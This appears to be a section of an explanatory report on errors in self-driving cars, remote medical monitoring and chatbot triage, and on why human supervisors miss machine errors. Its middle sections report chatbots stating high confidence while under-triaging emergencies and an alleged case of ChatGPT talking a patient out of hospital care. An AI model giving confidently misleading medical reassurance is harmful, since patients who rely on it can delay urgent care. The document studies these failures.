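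By Waymo's account, this was mainly a planning error, because the system detected the water but responded wrongly. If the software had mistaken the water for dry road, it would have been a detection error. WFTV's *Software flaw causes Waymo vehicles to misidentify floodwater as road* (2026) describes the defect as a detection error, which contradicts the recall report. The repair depends on the type of error, because better detection won't stop a car from driving into water it has already detected, and better planning only helps if the car detects the water.

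The boundary between detector errors and planner errors is less clear when the detector is uncertain. Waymo gave no cause for the defect in its report. Stopping on a fast road is also risky, and a planner has to weigh that risk against the risk of going on. Suppose that stopping leads to a crash once in 1,000 times, while entering impassable water leads to an equally bad one once in ten. The planner should then stop if the chance that the water is impassable is above 1%, because 1% of one in ten is one in 1,000. A planner with a threshold of 30% would drive into water it should avoid. A planner with the right threshold would do the same if the detector put the chance at 0.5% when it was really 50%. Only the car's internal records could show which part was at fault.

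Waymo tightened its weather limits. On the day of the incident, it also changed the maps of all 3,791 recalled cars to keep them off faster roads when and where floods were likely. These restrictions can work even if the planner hasn't been fixed, but they rely on knowing about the flood in advance.

In May, after the restrictions had taken effect, several Waymo cars got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta. Waymo said the flooding began before the official flash flood advisory went out, though such alerts are only one of the inputs it uses. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes one trip on which a car carrying a videographer for the newspaper got stuck three times. She said the car drove into one flooded road at normal speed, and under a bridge it took the lane with more water, although cars were getting through more easily in the other.

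If the car didn't slow down, it may have failed to detect the water, which would be a different error from the one in San Antonio. A passenger's impression isn't enough to confirm this. Waymo said it would improve its cars' ability to "detect and avoid" flash floods. It did not answer AJC's question about how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main.

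A single defect can involve errors of both perception and planning. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. NHTSA's listed remedy includes software to avoid entering a zone and to detect when the car is already in one. Waymo's school-bus defect looks more like a planning error, since NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off too early.

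### Where an error is visible

Engineers can most easily tell planning errors from detection errors in a modular design, where each step produces an output they can read. The NTSB could build its second-by-second account because Uber's system recorded a label and a predicted path for the woman. If a log omits a cyclist who was there, the fault lies in detection or an earlier step. If it includes the cyclist with the right speed and a sensible predicted path, engineers look at the planner.

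An end-to-end design replaces most or all of these steps with one trained model, which takes in sensor data and outputs a path or steering and braking commands. If the car drives at the cyclist, the path is clearly wrong, but there may be no record of whether the model failed to detect her or predicted that she would stop. Correcting the error usually means retraining the model with more examples of that kind, which can also change how the car drives in other situations.

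End-to-end designs exist because dividing a system into modules also causes errors. When a detector reduces an odd object to "unknown, 2 metres wide", it discards details that might have shown which way the object was about to move. Developers can train an end-to-end model to use whatever in the raw data helps it drive well, including things that nobody thought to label. In the Tempe crash, much of the problem arose when one module passed its result to another. An end-to-end model would have no rule that discards an object's history when its label changes, but it could still learn an equally bad behaviour that would be harder to find.

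Some developers compromise by training an end-to-end model to output both a driving path and a list of the objects it detects. The list makes the model easier to inspect, but a correct list doesn't prove that the path depends on it. The model might list a cyclist but choose a path that doesn't take her into account. Engineers can test for this by erasing her from a recording and running the model on it again. If the path stays the same, her presence didn't affect it.

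Modular systems have a similar limit, because many of their modules are trained models. Uber's records show that the software labelled the woman a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, but they don't show why.

### When the system doesn't recognise poor visibility

An empty list of objects can mean that the road is clear or that the sensors can't detect what is on it, and the two cases call for very different driving. Suppose there is a vehicle ahead 20% of the time, and a camera system detects it 99% of the time in clear air but only 40% of the time in glare. The chance that there is a vehicle ahead despite an empty list is then 0.25% in clear air and 13% in glare. The car therefore needs separate software to check whether the cameras are working well enough to trust.

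Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone, and it added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. NHTSA is investigating whether that software works in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is a driver-assistance system despite its name. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also describes crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

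In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. The case involves about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The analysis was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). NHTSA has not yet determined whether the cars have a defect.

Tesla began work on an update to the degradation software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla has also said that a newer way of processing camera data eliminates the problem with glare. NHTSA said in March that it didn't know when Tesla had released this change or which cars had it.

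The latest official document, NHTSA's letter *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), gave Tesla until 12 August to respond. NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the warning of degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA thinks the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that the drivers may not have known that FSD's vision was degraded or that they needed to intervene.

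More sensitive degradation software would catch more cases of real glare, but it would also interrupt drivers more often when the cameras were working well, and drivers might start to ignore it. NHTSA asks Tesla how it chose the thresholds and what it gave up when it reduced needless braking in poor visibility. Uber faced a similar choice when it added a delay to prevent false alarms.

### Rare situations and distribution shift

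Fog and glare can also cause errors because they are rare in a model's training data. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was built or tested on and those it encounters in use. Driving models learn largely from recordings, most of which show ordinary traffic in good visibility. Training usually aims to reduce the average error across all examples, so a rare condition has little influence on the result unless developers give it more weight.

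A detector's average test result can hide poor performance in rare conditions. Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of vehicles in clear air and 20% in dense fog, and one test image in 1,000 shows dense fog. Its overall miss rate is 0.52%. On a morning when 30% of a fleet's driving is in dense fog, the rate rises to 6.35%, about twelve times as high, although the software has not changed. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for figures that would reveal such a gap: how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data Tesla used to train and test its degradation software, and how often the software was right.

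A model's confidence may give little warning that it is wrong. Many classifiers score each possible label and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose an overturned boat scores 4 for "vehicle" and 1 each for "pedestrian" and "cyclist". The usual formula raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives 91% for "vehicle". This percentage only compares the three labels with each other, so it can be high even when none of them fits. Adding a label for unknown objects avoids forcing them into the wrong category, but the rest of the system then needs a safe way to handle them. Uber's software had such a label but treated every object assigned to it as stationary.

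Fleets encounter rare situations far more often than individual drivers do. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter a situation that occurs once in ten million miles about once every thousand years. Waymo's fleet, which drives four million miles a week, would encounter it about every two and a half weeks.

Tesla argues that this kind of scale makes its system safer. In a post that NHTSA quotes, it says that its cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to strange situations "no matter how rare". More driving does produce more examples of rare events, which are valuable for training, but developers still have to find them among billions of miles of ordinary driving. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged. Near misses in fog are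 probably harder to find than crashes.

Developers also have to act on what they learn from test drives. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely saw people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had trained its operators to watch for these pedestrians, but its software still could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

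## How errors arise in remote diagnosis and monitoring

A remote medical case also passes through several steps, and an early error can carry through to the end. The patient describes symptoms or a sensor takes a reading, a network transmits the information, and a clinician or a program interprets it and gives advice. The patient usually then decides whether to follow the advice.

Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes feels thirsty and slightly sick one evening. Her body makes almost no insulin, so she has to inject it. If she takes too little, her body burns fat instead of sugar, and acids called ketones build up in her blood. This condition, diabetic ketoacidosis, can kill her without treatment. She wears a glucose sensor that sends readings to her phone and her clinic, and she asks a chatbot whether she needs to see a doctor tonight.

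A sensor could be wrong, or its readings might never reach the clinic. A patient might not mention to a chatbot that she has been vomiting, and the chatbot might underestimate the danger. Even if none of these errors occurs, she might decide to wait until morning to seek care.

### What a video call leaves out

If she called a doctor by video instead, the doctor could see whether she looked drowsy and could ask about vomiting. But the doctor couldn't smell the ketones on her breath, press on her abdomen or test her blood. How much this matters depends on the illness.

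*Assessment of Clinician Diagnostic Concordance With Video Telemedicine* (Demaerschalk et al., 2022) covers 2,393 patients of the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, who had a video visit in the spring of 2020 and then saw a clinician in person about the same problem within 90 days. The two diagnoses matched in 86.9% of cases. The rate was 96.0% for psychiatric cases, where most of the evidence comes from conversation, but only 77.3% for ear, nose and throat cases, where the clinician often has to look inside the patient.

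That leaves 313 patients whose diagnosis changed, but the use of video didn't necessarily cause every change. Two doctors who see the same patient in person sometimes disagree too, and an illness can become easier to recognise over 90 days. The study also left out patients who had no in-person visit afterwards. Some of them had simple problems that the video visit solved, and others may have had a wrong diagnosis that nobody corrected.

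Triage software receives even less information than a doctor on video. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compared two patient-facing triage tools with the urgency levels that nurses had recorded for 10,030 emergency department cases. The nurses could measure vital signs and watch the patient, while the tools received neither kind of information. Both tools under-triaged acute neurological complaints more often than other cases. This may be partly because a nurse can see a drooping face or hear slurred speech, which patients may not notice in themselves.

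### Sensors that give wrong readings

A home sensor can supply some of the missing measurements, but the patient has to trust it. In November 2025, Abbott and the FDA warned that some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could read falsely low for long periods. By then Abbott had received reports of 736 serious injuries worldwide that might have been due to the fault, 57 of them in the US. It had also received reports of seven deaths, none in the US. Abbott traced the fault to one production line, which had made about three million of the sensors distributed in the US.

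A falsely low reading is dangerous because it prompts the patient to raise her glucose when it may already be too high. Suppose the woman's true level is 280 milligrams per decilitre, which is far too high, but her sensor shows 65, which is too low. She eats something sugary and delays her insulin, which both raise her glucose further. If the sensor still reads low an hour later, she does the same again. The error can therefore cause ketoacidosis, which the sensor is meant to help her avoid.

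She could catch the error by testing a drop of blood from her finger, which measures glucose independently of the sensor. She has a reason to do this if the reading doesn't fit how she feels, but many people wear a sensor so they can stop pricking their fingers. Some insulin pumps take readings directly from a sensor and adjust the dose automatically. A falsely low reading makes the pump cut the insulin without anyone deciding to, much as a false detection makes a self-driving car brake or steer.

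The US reports amount to about one serious injury for every 53,000 sensors from that line. The true rate could be higher, because people often don't report an injury or connect it with a sensor. It could also be lower, because some of the reported injuries may have had other causes. Most of the sensors may have worked properly, in which case the risk was concentrated in the people who wore the faulty ones.

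Pulse oximeter errors affect some groups of patients more than others. An oximeter shines red and infrared light through a fingertip and estimates the blood's oxygen level from how much of each gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the devices tend to read too high on darker skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared hospital patients' oximeter readings with arterial blood tests. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, which usually causes little alarm, the true level was dangerously low (below 88%) in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

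At home, both figures would probably be lower, because fewer people there have dangerously low oxygen. But a remote clinic that told everyone to call if their reading fell below 92% would still miss a larger share of the Black patients who needed help. Repeating the reading wouldn't help much, because the patient's skin is the same each time. A higher threshold would catch more of these patients but also cause more false alarms.

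### Lost, stale and mislabelled readings

A correct reading can still mislead if transmission to the clinic fails. Suppose the woman's phone loses its connection at 10 p.m., when her glucose is 140, and her glucose rises to 320 by 1 a.m. If the clinic's screen keeps showing the last value it received, the night nurse sees a normal number. The screen could avoid this by showing the age of the reading, or by alerting the nurse to call her after three hours without data.

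Missing units can also cause errors. Many countries measure glucose in millimoles per litre, and a reading of 16 in those units is about 288 in milligrams per decilitre. A program that dropped the unit could treat this dangerously high reading as 16 milligrams per decilitre, which is low enough to be fatal. This error is easy to catch, because a conscious patient is very unlikely to have a level that low.

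A plausible reading from the wrong person is hard to catch because the cuff, the network and the server can all be working as designed. If a husband borrows his wife's blood-pressure cuff, his reading goes into her record, and the clinic might change her medicine because of it. A server can also receive the right data but fail to pass on the alert, as has happened with heart monitors.

### What patients tell a chatbot

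Errors are harder to trace when the information comes from the patient's own words. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information is lost between a patient and a chatbot. In that study, two people described the same headache and got opposite advice.

Researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different large language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), the type of program behind a chatbot. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants read one or two of ten medical scenarios, listed the conditions that might be responsible, and chose a next step on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed in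 advance on the right next step for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as these users on the next step (43% overall), but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenario was.

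The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. When participants described the scenario in their own words, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, averaged over the three models. This was 26 percentage points lower than when the models read the full text, which suggests that the models never received important details. In about half or more of the conversations where a relevant condition did come up, participants left it out of their final answers.

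Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, which limited the model's likely answers. The models also made mistakes. One recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

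People ignored correct suggestions, apparently because they couldn't tell which ones were right. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly more than if they had chosen from the models' suggestions at random.

The participants weren't ill. Someone with a real headache might describe it better or try harder to get a clear answer, but panic or confusion might make them describe it worse. The experiment took place between August and October 2024, and chatbots have improved since then. Better models alone may not help much, though, because the tested models already named the right conditions nearly every time when they had the full text. To do as well with users, a chatbot would have to ask for the missing details and make clear which of its suggestions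 matters most.

### Early and incomplete information

Even a complete description of a patient's symptoms gives a chatbot only part of the information usually needed for a diagnosis. Doctors usually start with a list of possible diagnoses, called a differential diagnosis, and narrow it down with an examination and tests. Rao and colleagues (2026), in *JAMA Network Open*, tested 21 language models on 29 cases at different stages of this process. The models failed more than 80% of the time when working from early, incomplete information, but less than 40% of the time on the final diagnosis.

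Part of this gap may arise because listing every condition that deserves attention is harder than naming one. But most people who ask a chatbot for help are at the early stage, with symptoms, perhaps one or two measurements, and no examination. A good score on complete cases is therefore weak evidence that a model can advise them.

A triage tool needs to detect when a dangerous condition is possible, even if it doesn't always give the right diagnosis. Suppose 100 people report the same thirst and nausea, and 95 of them have a stomach bug while five have ketoacidosis. A program that always diagnosed a stomach bug would be right for 95 of them, but if it also told everyone to rest at home, it would miss all five emergencies.

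Software also has to distinguish between a symptom that the patient doesn't have and one that nobody has asked about. For part of its analysis, *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* counted symptoms as absent if the records didn't mention them. A program that does this when assessing real patients makes the same mistake as a car that assumes the road is clear because it has detected no objects.

### The ChatGPT Health test

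After interpreting a case, a program must also recommend how urgently the patient should seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested this step in January 2026, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results.

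The researchers tested each of the 60 cases with 16 variations of the prompt, which gave 960 responses. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether the prompt included a remark that might sway the judgement of urgency, and whether it included an obstacle to getting care. Half of the cases had a single correct answer, and ChatGPT Health's results on those were as follows.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
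| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | Not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | Not possible |

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, ChatGPT Health over-triaged about 65% of non-urgent cases and under-triaged about 52% of emergencies. The abstract describes the most dangerous failures as concentrated in "non-urgent presentations (35%) and emergency conditions (48%)". These percentages look like failure rates, but they are the shares of cases that ChatGPT Health triaged correctly.

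The 52% covers only two illnesses, however. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis in five of 32. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies (a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and it sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. With all six illnesses weighted equally, it under-triaged the patient in 17% of responses. Neither percentage estimates the error rate in real emergencies, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers chose.

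In the ketoacidosis case, the error resembled the one that took a Waymo taxi into floodwater, because the program recognised the danger but chose the wrong response. One answer stated that the pattern fitted early or mild ketoacidosis, but treated the patient's alertness and ability to drink as reassuring and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All five errors came from the version with laboratory results rather than the one with symptoms alone. The extra measurements may have given the program more findings to treat as reassuring.

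In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's answers repeatedly described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. But in the version with measurements, the patient's carbon dioxide was high and his oxygen was low. Someone who is breathing hard normally has low carbon dioxide, so a high level is a sign that the lungs are starting to fail.

In cases that needed no doctor, however, adding measurements to the symptoms reduced ChatGPT Health's over-triage rate from 95.3% to 34.4%. Some of the over-triage is easy to defend. For example, ChatGPT Health recommended medical attention in 31 of 32 responses about a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, and many patients would want that advice even though the cause was harmless. But so much over-triage could overwhelm clinics if millions of people followed the advice.

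Adding measurements also affected whether ChatGPT Health showed its crisis message, which should appear when a user may be at risk of suicide. In one scenario, the message appeared in all 16 responses without measurements and in none of the 16 with them. In another, it appeared in all 16 with measurements and in seven of the 16 without. Across seven scenarios that mentioned suicidal thoughts, it appeared in 41 of 224 responses, with no clear relation to how serious the risk was.

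### Objections to the test

According to Medical Economics, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the company had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access at the time. The test presented each case in a single message, and the prompt required the program to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question first.

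Some of the journal's reviewers had similar concerns. In the peer review file for the paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues, one reviewer said that the prompts didn't resemble what a real patient would write. The reviewer added that the test was smaller than its 960 responses suggested, because most of the prompt variations hardly affected the answer. The researchers replied that their cases were complete and well organised, so ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better with real patients' incomplete messages.

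OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether conversation gives a chatbot more or less information than a written case. OpenAI assumes that follow-up questions will fill the gaps, while the researchers assume that real patients will leave out details that a written case includes. Bean and colleagues found that the models ended up with too little information even though they could ask questions, which supports the researchers. But the models they tested were more than a year older than ChatGPT Health, and newer ones may ask better questions.

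### Repeating the test with other models

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia, where they work. When they varied how the case was worded and how the model had to answer, the share of answers counted as not urgent enough changed considerably for the two emergencies behind the 52% figure.

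| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | One of four letters | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |

The answers behind the 50% score were less alarming than the score itself, which seems to confirm the original result. In the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check her glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the results were high or she couldn't test. Two of the six models then had to reduce each answer to one of the four letters, and they often chose "within 24–48 hours". When the models had to pick a letter themselves in reply to the same message, they chose the emergency department every time.

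This doesn't prove that the models' advice was right and the scoring wrong. Each format produced a new answer, so the models may really have recommended less urgent care when they wrote in prose, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. Their earlier experiment with different cases found the opposite effect. Three models recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in all 25 free-text answers, but in no more than six of 25 when they had to choose a letter. An earlier version of the paper claimed that natural conversation rescues the models' performance, but the current version withdraws that as a general claim.

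About 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on information the model didn't have, such as a glucose reading. A real patient could supply it in the next message, but the test ended after one message. A better test would script the patient's replies in advance, so the model could request the missing information before giving its final advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important missing experiment in the field, but they haven't run it either.

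They also question whether the asthma patient needed the emergency department at all. A physician who reviewed some of the answers thought that, in the version of the case without measurements, it was appropriate for the patient to be seen within a day or two. This was one physician's view of a small sample, while the original researchers based their standard on published guidelines and the agreement of three physicians. But if qualified doctors disagree about a case, it is less certain that a chatbot got it wrong than if the chatbot had missed a stroke.

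The 52% therefore isn't a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general. The narrower finding, that models can underestimate an emergency that is still developing, has more support. With the original prompt, the six newer models sent the asthma patient without measurements to the emergency department in only four of 12 responses. Their accuracy across all 60 cases was also close to ChatGPT Health's on the same versions, at 81.8% compared with 80.0%. Neither study tested how ChatGPT Health performs in a full conversation, which is what patients would need to know.

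OpenAI says its models have improved since then. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, with those from older models and other physicians. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often missed warning signs or failed to refer the patient to care. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own evaluation of written answers. It doesn't show whether patients would provide the right details or follow the advice, which is where Bean and colleagues found the largest losses.

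### Deciding urgency with fixed rules

Another approach is to let a language model read the patient's message but not decide how urgent the case is. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, describe such a service at Noora Health, whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp. A language model picks out the symptoms and relevant details from each message, using a vocabulary that clinicians wrote, and fixed rules determine whether they indicate an emergency.

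If the service misses an emergency, its staff can check whether the model missed a symptom or the rules gave it too little weight. A modular self-driving car has the same advantage over an end-to-end one. The service also shares the modular car's weakness, because its rules can't use a detail that the model failed to extract or that the vocabulary doesn't include.

The new system has triaged 152,421 questions and flagged 18.7% of them as emergencies. Jagga and colleagues report an over-escalation rate of 17.8%, with no increase in missed emergencies. Both findings rely on nurses marking the system's mistakes, so they leave out any emergency that the system and the nurse both missed.

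### From advice to action

The patient then has to decide whether to trust the advice, and a chatbot's stated confidence is little help. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence along with each recommendation. The chatbots reported high confidence 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 cases where they under-triaged an emergency. In the study by Bean and colleagues, one participant explained a choice by saying the AI had seemed confident.

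Software can also improve patients' decisions. Cotte and colleagues looked at what patients intended to do before and after using an AI symptom checker, and at the care they actually sought. The tool reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care, according to Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*. Symptom checkers usually ask a series of questions, while a chatbot often leaves the patient to decide what to mention. This may explain why the result was better than in the chatbot experiment, although the two studies also differed in their participants and in what they measured.

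Accurate advice helps only if the patient follows it. In the Japanese study of home heart-rhythm alerts, fewer than a quarter of the people who got an alert reported seeing a doctor within three months. Patients can also be harmed by following bad advice, and the harm can grow the longer they rely on it. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI over advice from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. He says he asked it about worsening symptoms for months and it talked him out of going to hospital, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. Weeks later, he had a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

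The Week's *How AI could change your trip to the doctors* reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. Winters's account is an allegation, and his conversations may look different in court. If it is accurate, though, ChatGPT failed to correct its advice over months of follow-up messages.

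## Why human supervisors miss machine errors

Patients and passengers usually can't tell when software is wrong, so hospitals and car companies often assign a trained person to catch its errors. A safety operator sits at the wheel of a test car, a clinician signs off on a program's diagnosis, and a remote assistant responds to a driverless taxi's requests for help. In the harm formula, they are meant to raise c, the share of errors that someone catches in time.

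Psychologists knew why supervising machines is difficult long before robotaxis existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft flight decks. She argued that designers may automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, but then leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

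Bainbridge called supervising an automated system "an impossible task". Engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, so its supervisor can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Suppose a program reads retinal photographs more accurately than the nurse who supervises it. When the two disagree, the nurse is more likely to be wrong, so overruling the program would usually make the result worse.

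### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny. It leads to two kinds of error, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a nurse might accept a "not urgent" rating for a patient who is gasping. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt, as when a nurse doesn't call a deteriorating patient because no alert arrived.

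In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how wrong advice affected 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

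Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong answer, because half of the cases in the flawed group came with correct advice. If physicians in that group did as well on the cases with correct advice as the other group did, they chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians probably never saw the errors, and the effect on those who did was probably larger.

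The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether a tool that is wrong half the time is worse than no tool. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study that did compare the performance of 223 healthcare professionals with a baseline. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but incorrect advice lowered accuracy below the baseline.

Experience only partly protects clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

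| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI product was fictitious, and few hospitals would knowingly buy one that was wrong in 30% of cases. But radiologists might have even more reason to trust a real product that made fewer errors.

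*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. This is a particular concern in telemedicine, because a doctor on video has fewer ways to check a program's diagnosis than one at the bedside.

### Warning doctors about doubtful answers

If doctors trust doubtful software answers as much as reliable ones, a warning on the doubtful answers might help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

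The control group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them a realistic idea of how often it was right. Each recommendation they saw also came with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green traffic light. The rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families. Physicians who received these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

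The benefit could therefore be quite small or nearly as large as the loss in the first trial. Because the physicians received both signals together, the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light probably mattered more, since it indicated which cases to scrutinise, while a benchmark score is the same for every case.

The traffic light also showed physicians the results of a check by other software, rather than only reminding them to be careful. This makes it more promising than a chatbot's own stated confidence. But the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, and planted errors may be easier for other models to detect than natural ones. If all the models make the same mistake about a rare disease, the light could be green on a wrong answer and make a physician even less likely to question it.

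*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of the software's reasoning, another possible remedy, don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

### Falling vigilance

Automation bias affects people who have looked at the software's output, but a supervisor can also miss an error because they aren't paying attention. Bainbridge, citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, argues that even a highly motivated person can't watch something effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

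Better software makes supervision harder. Suppose an operator supervises a test car for 100 miles a day, and the car makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 miles. The operator has to intervene about once every ten working days. If the developer cuts the error rate to one in 100,000 miles, the operator will go an average of 1,000 working days, or about four years, between dangerous errors. An error could still come at any moment, so the operator needs to watch just as closely every day.

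Uber's operator in Tempe was looking down, which is an obvious failure of monitoring. An operator can also fail less obviously, by looking at the road without checking whether the car is responding to it correctly. A camera that tracks eye movements would catch an operator looking down but might not catch this kind of failure.

Bainbridge was sceptical of simple ways to keep people alert. Some plants made operators write down instrument readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making the computer fail more often would give operators more to do, but they would stop trusting it. She concluded that automatic alarms have to detect rare abnormalities. Someone still has to notice when an alarm fails, and operators are unlikely to check one that has worked acceptably for years.

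### Alarm fatigue

People who receive too many false or trivial alarms start to ignore them, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. Bainbridge warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights would "confuse rather than help".

If a nurse monitors 300 patients at home and each patient's device sends an alert every two days on average, the nurse receives 150 alerts a day. At four minutes each, they would take ten hours, which is longer than most shifts. Even a nurse who takes every alert seriously has to skip or skim some of them. If only three of the 150 are real emergencies, the nurse will also learn from experience that the next alert is almost certainly not an emergency.

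More staff would reduce the workload but wouldn't make the alerts more believable. A stricter threshold could help with both, but it might remove the alert for one of the three real emergencies. A better option is to make the alerts more accurate, for example by requiring a second abnormal reading when the condition develops slowly enough to allow it.

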